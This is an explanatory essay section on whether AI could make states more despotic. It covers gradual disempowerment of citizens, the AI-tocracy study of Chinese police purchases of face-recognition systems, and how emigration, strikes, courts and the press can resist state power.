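A weak state can also lose touch with its citizens. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues imagine an agency that asks the public to comment on a proposed rule. Officials used to take a well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cared about the subject, because it took effort to write. Once AI can write such letters for everybody, the agency may receive a million of them, all from real people, and learn little about how strongly anyone feels. AI could help officials read the letters,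 but a well-argued letter would still not show that its writer had made an effort.

A state can be weak and despotic at the same time. It might fail to tax a company whose AI is better than its own while monitoring every payment that poor families make. Weakness can also lead to despotism, because voters who feel unsafe might demand the extra surveillance that Hendrycks and colleagues warned about.

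The corridor is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast, because there is no agreed way to measure the strength of a society. But it shows that the strong claim focuses on how much power the state would gain from AI and largely leaves out what everyone else would gain.

### Citizens the state no longer needs

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that society could lose its ability to check the state without any ruler planning it. As long as a state depends on its citizens, it has good reason to educate them, keep them healthy and avoid provoking them. If AI did most of the work, the state could tax the companies that owned the AI. If machines also did the policing and fighting, the state would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

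Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that people could lose several kinds of leverage at once, because AI can replace their labour, their expertise and their participation in politics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how this loss could become hard to reverse. Wages would shrink as a share of national income, most income would go to the owners of capital and land, and other people could no longer regain influence by working hard.

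Some historical evidence supports the argument. Bullock and colleagues cite Sam van Noort, who argues that factory jobs helped bring about democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Countries that live on oil are another comparison, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing many people, and many of them are dictatorships. But a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over long periods, found no general tendency for oil to make a country less democratic. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and remained one.

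More direct evidence comes from China. The political scientist Xu Xu reported in 2021 that counties arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods after they acquired digital surveillance systems. He argues that a government that can identify its most determined opponents no longer has to keep everyone else content. The counties still needed their workers, so this is evidence about how information helps a ruler more than about what happens when machines replace workers.

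Democracies already spend a great deal on people whose labour they don't need. Pensioners, for example, do well in most rich countries because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that voting rights may not last once voters have nothing else to bargain with. This is possible, but a government would have to be both willing and able to remove those rights, and courts and opposition parties would have a long time to notice.

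Their argument is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a totalitarian order. Stalin forced farmers into collectives because he wanted their grain, and punished people who left their jobs because he wanted the factories to run. A ruler whose machines could produce the grain and run the factories would have fewer reasons to direct anyone's work, schooling or family life. He might leave people alone in poverty and watch for trouble. He would want more control than that only if he had a motive that doesn't depend on output, such as religion, ideology or fear.

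### Face recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether AI helps an authoritarian state control people. They searched almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 companies that make face-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts for public security. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

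They also used news reports to count 9,267 cases of local unrest between 2014 and 2020. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott threats. They then compared unrest in each prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, with what its police bought in the next three months.

Police bought more after unrest, but the effect was modest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest, or about 18 events, was followed by a rise of about 0.20 standard deviations in purchases. That is less than one extra contract, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture every three months.

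Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore made a second estimate using only the differences in unrest that local weather could explain, mainly on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep people off a city's streets but has no obvious effect on what its police buy months later. The second estimate was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38.

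They then asked whether the technology worked. Weather that usually goes with unrest had a smaller effect on unrest in places whose police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result probably isn't just due to some cities being richer or more modern. Police forces that bought more AI also hired fewer people afterwards, and a larger share of those they hired had skilled desk jobs. This fits the idea that AI reduces the labour needed for surveillance.

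The companies also gained. Two years after their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, they had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can support each other, but they don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

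One weakness is that the measure of unrest comes from news reports. If police with better cameras also became better at keeping protests out of the news, some of the apparent fall in unrest would be a fall in reporting. The data also end before police could buy recent language models, so the results concern facial recognition software, not software that reads people's messages.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later paper by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import face-recognition AI from China, especially in years of unrest. Their political institutions tended to get worse in the same period, though this doesn't show that the imports caused the decline.

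The protests in China in November 2022 suggest that the state's control was still limited. After a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, crowds in many cities demonstrated against the government's pandemic rules, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. Within weeks the government dropped most of the rules, although the virus was already spreading too fast to contain and the economy was suffering. Surveillance hadn't prevented the protests, but it helped police trace some of the protesters through their phones and punish people afterwards.

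Local governments made the purchases in the main estimates of Beraja and colleagues, so the results suggest that repression can grow without unified coordination. Police in a distant city could order more cameras after a protest without anyone in Beijing knowing about it. Each police force could also use its own system without sharing records with other provinces.

But the local governments weren't acting independently of the centre. National surveillance programmes encouraged these purchases, and local officials in China know that unrest can end their careers. Like the German officials who worked towards Hitler, they moved in the same direction without detailed orders because they shared an incentive. The main estimates also leave out purchases by provinces and the central government, which matter most in some of the most heavily policed places. In Xinjiang, for example, the provincial government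 issued almost 40% of the police contracts for AI. Chinese repression therefore needs a strong centre that sets priorities, but much less unity than the strong claim describes.

### How people can resist

People outside the government can use AI too. Goldfarb expects it to spread widely, and an opposition group with good AI could translate leaflets, check official statistics or find weaknesses in a prosecutor's case. Bullock and colleagues put some hope in privacy tools, including software that can analyse encrypted data without revealing it. A hospital could use this software to let researchers study its records without showing them any patient's illness. Such tools work best where the law protects them, because a dictator can ban encryption and treat anyone who still uses it as a suspect.

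Leaving the country was the most effective form of resistance in East Germany. About 3 million people had left by 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans escaped across it. Many who stayed joined the protests that brought the regime down, despite the Stasi's files on millions of them. Automated border checks make it harder to leave unnoticed. A ruler who didn't need workers might also be glad to see his critics go, as Fidel Castro apparently was when he let about 125,000 Cubans sail to Florida in 1980.

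Strikes depend even more on workers being needed. In Poland the trade union Solidarity had about 10 million members by 1981, and the government had to declare martial law to suppress it. AI that could run the shipyards would take away most of the strikers' power. Some workers might gain power, at least for a while, because a government that relied on AI would need electricians, chip suppliers and technicians to keep its data centres running. But there would be few enough of them for a ruler to pay them well or watch them closely.

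Independent courts can stop a system that individuals can't. The Dutch government used a program called SyRI to combine records from many agencies and look for people likely to commit welfare fraud, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the program worked. The government then stopped using SyRI. Campaign groups were able to bring the case because they knew the program existed.

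The press often supplies that knowledge, and a government can weaken the press without censoring anyone. Rozenshtein imagines a president who, during a scandal, uses an AI system to send each voter a different reassuring story and bury the news under millions of other messages. American constitutional law puts no limit on how much the government may say. Newspapers could still publish the truth, and judges could still rule against the president, but many voters might never hear about either.
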